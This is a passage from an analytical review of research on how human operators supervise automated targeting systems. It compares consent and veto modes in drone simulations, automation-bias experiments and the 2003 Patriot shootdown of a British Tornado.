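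The pilots had advantages that a weapons operator may lack. They could in principle find the planted conflicts by comparing the clearance with their instruments, the regulations and what they knew of the aircraft. They could also see the aircraft respond, and often had time to correct it. A targeting operator may have only the software's evidence and no chance to correct a mistake after launch. Every descent in the experiment contained a conflict, whereas an operator with a good classifier may see hundreds of correct proposals before a wrong one. These differences suggest that the pilots' results could overstate how well targeting operators would catch errors, although a weapons console that presents one simple decision might be easier to supervise than a 757's flight computer.

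The pilots also faced no deliberate deception, whereas an enemy can imitate a civilian aircraft or hide among real ones, so a target that looks slightly unusual may be a disguised attacker or a civilian. The pilots knew what they were flying, so they had to judge whether an instruction was sensible and whether the automation was carrying it out properly, but not whether the software had correctly identified an object.

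## Drone simulations: approval and veto compared

The aviation studies looked at consent and exception separately, in tasks where nobody fired a weapon. Engineers who wanted one person to control several drones had a reason to compare the two modes directly, because every request for approval takes the operator's time. In 2007 a Predator drone still needed a crew of two, and the US Department of Defense wanted to know when one pilot could safely control several aircraft. The resulting experiments were small, and two of the best known seem to contradict each other.

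### Ruff's two studies

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 participants control one, two or four simulated drones. Participants worked manually, under consent or under veto, with a decision aid that was correct 100% or 95% of the time. The researchers measured how efficiently participants completed the mission and how often they caught wrong advice. Participants also rated their workload, situation awareness and trust in the automation.

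Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, report that consent gave the highest performance and situation awareness of the three modes, though not always the best workload ratings. Under manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of drones rose. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, when the aid was less reliable, trust declined as participants took on more drones but improved when they were actively involved in planning and carrying out decisions.

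The less reliable aid had a 5% error rate, the same as in the worked example. Each participant therefore had few errors to catch, so results from 12 people give only a rough idea of how well operators detect them.

Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2004) returned to the comparison in *Exploring Automation Issues in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, and later papers disagree about what they found. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) cite both the earlier study and this one as showing that consent was superior, but Cummings and Mitchell write that the 2004 study found no difference, as does the detailed account by Mitchell and colleagues. Cummings and Mitchell co-wrote all three papers, so the 2007 claim is probably a slip made in summarising two studies in one sentence.

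The study consisted of two experiments. In the first, participants supervised two or four drones, and neither performance nor workload differed significantly between consent and veto. The second used four drones throughout and varied the length of the veto window. Performance still did not differ between consent and veto, but shorter windows increased workload and worsened performance.

The modes may have come out equal because of how participants used the veto. When the software announced an action, they consistently carried it out themselves instead of letting the window run out, so in effect they were working under consent with a deadline. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that they may not have evaluated the recommendations properly, or may not have trusted the software. But a careful operator who had checked a recommendation and agreed with it might also act early. The main advantage of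 a veto is that correct proposals need no response. Acting early gives that up, so operators could hardly keep doing it with 120 targets an hour.

### Four drones and four kinds of support

Cummings and Mitchell also recruited 12 participants, a mixture of students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel. Each supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences in the simulator described earlier. The researchers assigned three people to each of four kinds of support:

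- manual: a table of deadlines and arrival times for each drone
- passive: the same information as a coloured timeline
- active: the timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them
- super active: the timeline, with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it

The veto group had up to 30 seconds to cancel each arming or firing. Participants in the other three groups had to give both commands themselves, arming within a 10-second window and firing within the 20-second window that followed. All participants had to reroute the drones when plans changed.

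After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant completed two 30-minute sessions with 19 targets. One session had 7 unexpected events, such as a new target, a new threat or a drone failure. The other had 13, some of them in groups of two or three within a minute. The simulation ran at about four times real speed, so a mission of several hours fit into each session.

Participants earned performance points for destroying the right targets and, when their orders required it, for photographing the damage afterwards. They lost points for attacking the wrong targets, flying into threats and returning late. Scores were significantly lower in the busy session than in the quiet one. The type of support made no significant difference in the quiet session. In the busy session, Mitchell and colleagues found that the veto group did best and the active group did worst, with a significant difference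 between the two. The veto group did not do significantly better than the manual or passive groups.

The scoring rule would tend to favour a veto because it treated a wrong attack as being as bad as a missed average target. An average target was worth 45 points, and operators lost 45 points for destroying a target that superiors had removed from the list. In the worked example, consent was better only if a wrong attack was more than 19 times as bad as a missed target. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that, despite its higher overall performance, a veto may not be feasible for releasing weapons and may better suit lower-risk work such as reconnaissance.

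### Why the active group did worst

The active software looked for periods when several drones would need to arm, fire or photograph damage at once. It highlighted these periods on the timeline and suggested delaying one of the attacks. The operator could then ask for a later deadline. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, and one made just before the deadline was certain to fail.

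In the busy session the active group made an average of 27 such requests, while no other group averaged more than 16. Participants often kept asking for a particular delay until the last moment, when they had almost no chance of getting it, and neglected the other drones in the meantime. Even when a request succeeded, moving the attack could create another conflict later in the schedule, because the software solved one conflict at a time.

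The display made this worse by highlighting every predicted busy period in the same way. Predictions for the next five minutes were highly likely to come true, but predictions for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less likely to. Participants had been told this, and in the quiet session they allowed for it. Under pressure, they treated all the predictions as equally likely and tried to fix the whole schedule when they needed to deal with the next few minutes.

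The manual group had no such warnings and used delays only for deadlines they were about to miss. They also had to keep comparing the table with the mission clock beside the map, so they looked at the map often. Participants in the active and passive groups concentrated on the timeline and in many cases sent drones through threats visible on the map.

Targeting software could have the same problem if it displays doubtful predictions as prominently as near-certain ones. But the poor result came from a tool for managing the schedule, so it is weak evidence about asking a person to approve an attack.

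### Awareness of the present and the future

Veto operators scored highest for understanding the current situation. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to their having fewer commands to give, which left more time to watch the screens. Veto operators did no better than the others at predicting what would happen next. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that watching was enough for noticing changes, but that these operators were less mentally engaged because they did not carry out the attacks themselves. An operator watching the software time an attack can see where everything is without having to work out when the drone will arrive and what else will need attention then.

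The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks, partly because the two accounts of the experiment differ on how awareness was measured. According to the journal article, the awareness scores came from questions participants answered in a chat window. Mitchell and colleagues say they dropped those answers because the answers did not agree with a separate rating based on observers' judgements, and used the rating instead. Both accounts give the same statistical results, so the published scores almost certainly come from the rating.

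The rating of operators' understanding of the present was based on how often drones flew into threats without the operator intervening, and how long they circled over targets that the operator had missed or that superiors had removed. In the other groups, a drone could circle because the operator forgot to fire. Under veto, the software fired by itself, so this happened less often whether or not the operator understood the situation. Some of the veto group's advantage may therefore come from automatic firing rather than better understanding.

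The veto group may not have had attention to spare. They took about as long as the manual group to answer the chat questions, and longer than the passive and active groups. Mitchell and colleagues think the veto group had to work harder mentally to follow a mission they were not carrying out, but the group's own workload ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other groups.

### Eight wrong targets

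Participants destroyed eight targets that superiors had removed from the list, seven in the busy session and one in the quiet session, a statistically significant difference. Each participant nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quiet one, or 36 and 24 chances across the group. The error rates were therefore about 19% and 4%. These rates are approximate because a participant whose drone never reached a removed target could not fire on it.

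The differences between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.878). Differences at least this large would be very common even if the type of support had no effect. With three people in each group, one or two extra mistakes could change the ranking.

Mitchell and colleagues write in their report's summary that drones destroyed a "friendly target" more often under veto. The body of the report shows that these were targets superiors had removed from the list, and that the manual group destroyed the most of these. The veto group destroyed more than the passive and active groups, but not significantly more. The experiment therefore does not show that a veto causes more attacks on friendly forces.

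Cummings and Mitchell suggest that automation bias may explain the veto group's mistakes, because these participants seemed content to let the software fire without checking its actions against the updated orders. This explanation is plausible but rests on very few cases. The three veto operators nominally had 15 chances to fire on a removed target, and Mitchell and colleagues count 13 attacks that the operators correctly cancelled. If the counts are comparable, the operators made about two mistakes.

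The operators used the veto box for only five of the 13 cancellations. In the other eight, they deleted the target from the drone's route, although this took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the problem and were not just clicking on boxes. Most successful interventions therefore changed the software's plan, which an operator can do before any veto window opens. A test that measured only use of the veto box would have missed most of the control these operators exercised.

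Participants in the manual group had to arm and fire every weapon themselves, yet they attacked more removed targets than any other group. This is evidence against the view that requiring a human action prevents wrong attacks. Mitchell and colleagues think these participants had fallen into an automatic pattern of scanning the displays, and there was usually little time between the order to cancel and the scheduled attack. Operators can carry out a familiar sequence of commands without reconsidering the target, much as they can approve requests by reflex.

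### Why the two teams seem to disagree

Cummings and Mitchell compare their active group with Ruff's consent group and conclude that consent produced the worst performance in their experiment. But the active group's software suggested delays and left the operator to request them. It never prepared a shot and waited for approval. The researchers themselves classified it as level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer suggests one option, while consent is level 5.

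Mitchell and colleagues say they left out levels 3 and 5 because these were similar to levels 4 and 6. On the most natural reading, they considered consent (level 5) close to the veto system when they designed the experiment, but close to the active system when they interpreted it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues later combined levels 4 and 5 into one category, management by consent, and cited the experiment as evidence that performance can fall dramatically under consent when workload rises. The experiment cannot support that conclusion about approving attacks. A fair test would need another group, whose software prepared each shot and fired only after the operator clicked.

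The operators also had to catch different kinds of mistake. In Ruff's first study, the aid could give wrong advice, while in Cummings and Mitchell's, superiors could have withdrawn permission for an attack. Neither result directly measures how well a person would notice that software had mistaken a bus for a missile launcher.

Small samples make the results even harder to compare. Ruff's first study had 12 participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three for each kind of support, so one unusually capable or careless person could shift a group's average considerably. Their participants were also new to the simulator, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that results could change significantly with expert operators.

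The experiments modestly support requiring the operator's consent when the machine's advice may be wrong, but that support comes from one study, and its authors did not find the advantage again two years later. The evidence is stronger that a heavy workload causes mistakes in either mode and that display design can matter more than the mode.

### Accepting proposals by habit and checking them again

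*The Evolution of a Distributed Command and Control Architecture* (Dunlap, 2006) describes a system that proposed plans for a group of armed drones, including which targets to attack and how to reach them. The operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit an alternative. Dunlap tested groups of four, six and eight drones, and limited the final design to four.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that operators in one of the experiments fell into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". At the higher levels of automation, the drones then killed more objects that were not targets. The operators had to approve each plan, but their consent had become perfunctory, as Billings feared it could. A rule requiring approval would not have prevented these attacks, because the operators had approved them.

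Other operators have gone to the opposite extreme and checked the automation too much. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises several years of experiments for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In one, participants rerouted one or three drones with three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high because they spent time checking an aid they knew could be wrong. An aid that needs this much checking may not save time, and an operator close to a deadline may have to stop checking it.

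Perhaps Dunlap's operators accepted too readily because the proposals were usually right, and Ruff and Calhoun's participants checked because they had time. Participants in a later experiment in the same series reported relatively low workload, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Both teams found that people adapted to the aid in ways that partly defeated its purpose. Ruff and Calhoun recommend that the software explain its reasoning and that the interface let operators check it quickly.

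They also found that automating two steps to different degrees slowed participants down. Participants first assigned new tasks to the drones and then rerouted them. They finished both jobs faster when the two had similar levels of automation, either high or low, than when one was high and the other low. In a second experiment with more and harder work, participants also performed better with similar levels. Ruff and Calhoun think that participants in the mixed conditions lost track of how much the software was doing and acted on a false assumption about it.

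This is a problem for any weapon that automates detection and labelling but requires approval to launch. Such a design may be justified because a launch is irreversible, but an operator used to leaving one step to the software may assume it is also handling another. The tasks in these experiments were assigning and routing drones, so the effect on decisions to fire could be larger or smaller.

According to the trade publication DroneLife, a November 2025 study in the *International Journal of Industrial Ergonomics* proposed a system that moves tasks between drone operators and automation during a mission. This could relieve an overloaded operator, but it does not show whether approval or veto works better. If the system also switched between the two modes, an operator who missed the change could wait for an approval request while the time to veto ran out.

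### How many drones one person can supervise

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues collected estimates from earlier simulations of how many vehicles one person could control. The table shows how much the computer did in each case. It also always handled the basic flying, such as keeping the aircraft stable.

| Task | Navigation | Mission decisions | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, no extra help | Manual | Manual | 1 |
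| Small drones with an autopilot | Consent | Manual | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Manual | Consent | 2 |
| Ruff's simulated drones | Consent or veto | Consent | 4 |
| Dunlap's armed drones | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences | Consent | A few options, or consent | 5 |
| Munitions searching a wide area | Automatic | Consent or veto | 8 |
| Cruise missiles redirected in flight | Automatic | Consent | 12 |

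The reviewers assigned these levels afterwards and describe them as approximate. "Consent" here includes software that only makes a suggestion. The reviewers conclude that an operator's capacity stays at four or five vehicles until software handles part of the navigation or the mission decisions, subject at most to the operator's veto.

However, the largest number in the table, 12, comes from a missile system that used consent for mission decisions. The missiles navigated themselves, and operators only had to redirect them to new goals. This suggests that automating flight and navigation can free much of the operators' time while they still approve the attack. The table does not show that an operator needs a veto over weapons, rather than approval, to supervise a large group.

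In most of the studies, a number of vehicles counted as manageable if expert observers thought the operator's performance acceptable. A later model, meant to be more exact, added up penalties for fuel use, missed targets and delays. The best number of armed drones came out at two to four, with a significant decline in performance beyond about five. If the model had given more weight to wrong attacks, the best number might well have been lower.

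Automation also has less effect on delays that occur because the operator has not noticed a problem. In the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, these delays accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one. More capable software can shorten the time needed to give a command, but someone still has to notice that a command is needed. The researchers expect this to limit how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles become.

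Overloaded participants coped in two ways. One participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes before noticing, and missed six. Ignoring some of the drones produced the better score, but under veto a drone can attack while nobody is watching it.

Civilian research has produced similar numbers. Aerospace America reports that researchers who ran tests at NASA's Langley Research Center said firmly that more than four aircraft per person would be problematic, according to a consultant who attended their presentation. One of the researchers cautioned that the result may not apply to every kind of drone operation, because it depends on what the operator is asked to do. Samantha Emerson, who leads a NASA-funded project on the same question, told Urban Air Mobility News that the right number of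 aircraft per operator also depends on the surrounding traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role.

Checking targets is one of the tasks that could reduce the number of drones an operator can handle. The earlier formula gave ten drones per operator when each drone needed one minute of attention after nine minutes alone. Adding a 40-second target check to each minute of attention cuts that to six, before allowing for any waiting.

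## Experiments in which people check a machine's identification of targets

The drone simulations mostly tested whether operators noticed a bad plan or a cancelled order. To catch a wrong label, an operator has to recognise the object independently of the software. Several experiments, most of them with students or online volunteers, have measured how well people do this by giving them wrong advice about what they were looking at. The results depend heavily on who checks and what evidence they have.

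### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 students and then 423 online volunteers play the part of a drone operator. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

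The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. It had no information about the photographs and disagreed with participants in half of the trials, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and the online volunteers in 67.3%. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy after a disagreement was only 53.8%. The volunteers' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

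The robot's appearance made little difference. Online volunteers reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. A label on a weapons console might therefore have a similar effect.

Whether this was overtrust depends on what participants could have known. They received no feedback on their answers, and the online volunteers rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is right 72% of the time and believes that a machine is right 90% of the time should follow it when it disagrees. The only clue that the robot was useless was that it disagreed with participants in six of the 12 trials. A robot that was right 90% of the time would still have disagreed with a typical student about four times, so the clue was easy to miss. The experiment is better evidence of how people treat a machine of unknown quality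 than of how they treat one whose error rate they know.

Participants also could not check the symbol again because it had disappeared, whereas an operator watching drone video can often look again. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Participants' doubt about their own memory clearly mattered, since students who changed their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

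In both experiments, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. This reluctance to kill would protect people better if an operator had to approve each attack than if the attack went ahead unless an operator vetoed it.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the features hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

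Participants changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation, but the recommendation matched that answer about half of the time. If they changed their answer only when the recommendation differed from it, they did so in roughly 46% of those cases, somewhat less often than Holbrook's participants.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. They scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% for those in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The estimate for the highest scores is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions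 correctly. A participant who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has also used the advice well, so switching is not in itself a mistake.

A larger problem is that participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Most of them could barely do the task, so they had little reason to defend their first answer.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets scored much higher in practice, with 77% correct against 52%. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets also switched to a wrong AI answer less often, in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice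 against 9.0% for the civilians. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and practice score, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the aid's description mentioned extensive testing as when it said testing was still under way. The civilians in the comparison group made almost no distinction between the two descriptions.

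Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, and treat this as a sign of aversion to algorithms. But these figures probably don't show whether the cadets were too sceptical. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that you can tell whether someone relied on a machine only if their first judgement differed from its advice. Kahn and colleagues say they selected such rounds, but their totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the cadet. If those rounds were included, a cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

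These results allow a rough test of the worked example's assumption that a proper check catches 80% of wrong labels. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, the cadets rejected about 69% of wrong labels (77 minus 8) and the civilians about 34%. At 63 checks an hour, an operator as good as the cadets would let through 1.0 wrong attack an hour under consent and 3.8 under veto. An operator like the civilians would let through 2.1 and 4.9. Consent still results in fewer wrong attacks than veto, but the difference shrinks from nearly sixfold in the original example to a little over twofold for an operator like the civilians.

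Military training may not explain the cadets' results, because the cadets and civilians differed in other ways. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022. The cadets also knew more about AI, were mostly men and all attended one selective institution. The gap persisted after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

### False alarms and misses

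The aids in these experiments labeled every object. Many real systems alert the operator only when they detect a possible target, and can fail either by raising false alarms or by missing targets. In a US Army report, *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) compared aids that only raised false alarms with aids that only missed targets.

Twenty-four university students acted as the gunner in a simulated tank. They looked for 10 enemy soldiers and 10 civilians along a 15-minute route while also supervising or driving a ground robot and answering spoken questions. A dot on the screen and a vibrating belt showed the direction of suspected enemies. Half of the students had an aid that was prone to false alarms and half had one that was prone to misses:

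| Aid | Enemies detected | Enemies missed | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Prone to misses | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Both aids were right in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%. Chen and Terrence cite a review which found that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none.

False alarms and misses affect operators differently. After many false alarms, people learn that an alert means little, so they respond slowly or ignore it. Researchers call acting on alerts "compliance". After many misses, people learn that the lack of an alert means little, so they keep searching for themselves and have less attention for other work. Trusting the machine when it gives no alert is called "reliance". However, Chen and Terrence cite a 2007 experiment in which false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, probably because people lost trust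 in the whole system.

In the tank simulator, the effect depended on how well students could control their attention, by their own rating. Students who said they were good at focusing and switching their attention behaved as the theory predicts. They ignored many alerts from the aid prone to false alarms, searched for themselves when the aid was prone to misses, and did better with the miss-prone aid. Students who rated their attention control as poor did the opposite. They followed the alerts even when many were false, which led them to the real enemies, but they also relied on the miss-prone aid to alert them and so missed targets. Chen and Terrence suggest that these students had more trouble doing several tasks at once and needed the help. Only 12 people used each aid, so this explanation is tentative, but it suggests that an armed force cannot assume one design will suit every operator.

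An operator who ignores alerts because so many are false lets the system attack harmless objects under veto, but not under consent. Frequent false alarms are therefore especially dangerous with a veto. Neither mode helps with targets the software misses, because there is no proposal to approve or stop. The experiment did not directly test this difference between consent and veto, because it counted the targets that students found, not mistaken attacks.

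### Pilots who kept the decision to fire

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested 12 professional pilots in a flight simulator. They had to follow a flight path, respond to abnormal lights and gauges, and attack cubes, spheres and pyramids on the ground with the matching weapon. The pilots always flew the aircraft and watched the instruments themselves, but Hancock automated the attacks to different degrees:

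- manual: the pilot found and identified the target, chose the weapon and fired
- partial: the computer found and identified the target and chose the weapon, and the pilot checked this and fired
- full: the computer did everything, including firing

The pilots followed the flight path most accurately with full automation and least accurately with none. (The averages printed for manual and automated flying imply the reverse, probably by mistake, since the rest of the paper reports that automation helped.) But they responded to the instruments faster with partial automation, in 3.28 seconds on average, than with full automation, in 3.81. Hancock's explanation is that a pilot who controls the weapon can look away, because nothing will fire without them. With full automation, the pilots had to keep watching in case the computer fired at the wrong thing.

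This is evidence against the common assumption that approving each attack always takes more attention than supervising an automatic system. Hancock describes no way for pilots to stop an automatic shot, so the experiment did not directly test a veto, but an operator with a veto has a similar reason to keep watching. The advantage might disappear if targets appeared more often or were harder to identify. Here they appeared about once a minute, half the rate in the worked example, and telling a cube from a pyramid is easy.

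In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target. With full automation, only one pilot failed to notice the error, but the others noticed it only after the weapon had fired. The pilots did much better than the volunteers in the other experiments, but the pilots knew that they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly.

Hancock recommends leaving the release of weapons to the pilot. The professionals' performance changed less between conditions than undergraduates' performance had in earlier experiments. Hancock warns that much of what researchers believe about automation may come from short-lived effects in people new to the task.

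### Judging first, explanations and time pressure

Operators might defer less if they made their own identification before seeing the software's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which interventions of this type reduced overtrust. But their own participants answered first and still changed their answers in most cases where the robot disagreed, so answering first is evidently not enough when people doubt their answer. It might still help, since none of these target experiments tested it against a comparison group that saw the advice first.

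Logging the operator's first judgement would also show whether they had examined the target and how often the software changed their mind. It would take more time, since the operator would have to identify every target, including the easy ones.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested medical specialists in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

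The experts worked against a time limit on half of the images. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, their errors were larger because they gave the AI's estimate more weight. It's unclear how this would apply to targeting, where a label of "friend" or "enemy" is either right or wrong, though giving the software more weight could change a close decision. Rosbach and colleagues report that some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched slightly more in harder rounds, but those rounds differed both in time and in how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

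Explanations have a mixed record too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that split an AI's advice into its component parts, found that richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice (their threshold, in signal detection terms) but not how well they told good advice from bad (their sensitivity). Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they introduced about two errors for each one they corrected. For a weapon, such overrides could still be worthwhile if a wrong attack is more than twice as bad as a missed target. But the ratio would probably be much worse with a classifier that is rarely wrong, because nearly every label the operator could override would be correct.

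An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), expert tutors and online volunteers judged tutoring decisions with an AI's help. When the AI gave a wrong label without explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and the volunteers 75.5%. When the AI added written reasoning, the tutors no longer did significantly better than the volunteers. Highlighting the relevant text did not notably change how much people relied on wrong advice.

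Two other approaches look more promising. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. A confidence score helps only if it tends to be lower when the software is wrong. An explanation that pointed to independent evidence would probably be more useful to a weapons operator.

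### From volunteers to trained crews

Volunteers probably follow wrong advice more often than trained crews would. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave experts tasks that matched their own work, and the studies that found bias under similar conditions had much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing if they are wrong. The cadets, tutors and pilots also followed wrong advice less often than people with less skill or training.

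Other differences suggest the opposite. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong half of the time, and Holbrook's robot was no better than chance. A classifier in service might be wrong once in 20 or 200 cases, which gives its operators good reason to trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The volunteers also completed only ten or twelve trials, whereas a crew may work for hours and become tired or bored.

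Volunteers in experiments don't have a commander who wants more targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force could also instruct personnel, through its procedures, to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Well-trained operators might approve more wrong labels than volunteers would by following those procedures.

The cadets' low error rate, about 8%, comes only from rounds in which they could verify the answer by looking. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because a hidden feature made visual checking impossible. Training is likely to help most when the operator has independent evidence and least when the screen shows little more than a label. The 8% figure is probably too optimistic for a tired crew supervising a classifier that is almost always right. Holbrook's 58% to 67% is probably too pessimistic for a crew who can look at the target again, but perhaps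 not for a crew who can't.

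## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Participants in these experiments risked nothing by accepting a wrong label. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, wrong labels led the US Army's Patriot missile batteries to shoot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Cummings, who ran one of the drone experiments with Mitchell, has described the Patriot of that time as a veto system in which operators had about 15 seconds to stop a shot. The evidence on the F/A-18 points to a veto, but the British inquiry into the Tornado describes a crew deciding whether to fire, which sounds more like consent.

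### How a Patriot battery classifies and fires

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control station with two operators. Its software tracks the objects the radar detects and classifies each one as an aircraft or a type of missile. The types include ballistic missiles, which climb high and then fall towards their target, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals and so threaten the battery itself. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) lists an object's flight profile, point of origin and compliance with airspace rules among the features the software uses. The operators see each classification as a symbol on their screen.

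The battery can also send a radio query like the one at the imagined airfield. Friendly aircraft answer through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Its modes include Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement (consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement (veto). In either mode, operators can also abort a missile in flight.

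The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thought automatic control was reasonable for Safeguard because the alternative was nuclear destruction and there was little at that altitude to confuse the computer. The Patriot works in lower and much busier airspace. Hawley's early studies suggested that its software was too "brittle" for these conditions, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

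This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not keep up with each step of a ballistic missile engagement. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army left the war confident in the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default.

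### The loss of the Tornado

The fullest official account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

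The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its flight profile met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen displayed it as one heading directly for the battery. The aircraft did not reply to an IFF query. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

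The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but there is no firm evidence that the IFF responded to any query during the mission. The air force had a procedure for IFF failures, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. The Patriot battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry found that this made the accident more likely, although it is unclear from its summary whether the power failure would have disabled the Tornado's Mode 1 as well.

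The criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The criteria also included the lack of an IFF reply. An operator might take a failed query as separate confirmation that the object was a missile, but the software had already counted the missing reply as a sign of one. The crew therefore had no independent evidence for the label, because the classification and the apparent confirmation both relied on the same broken equipment.

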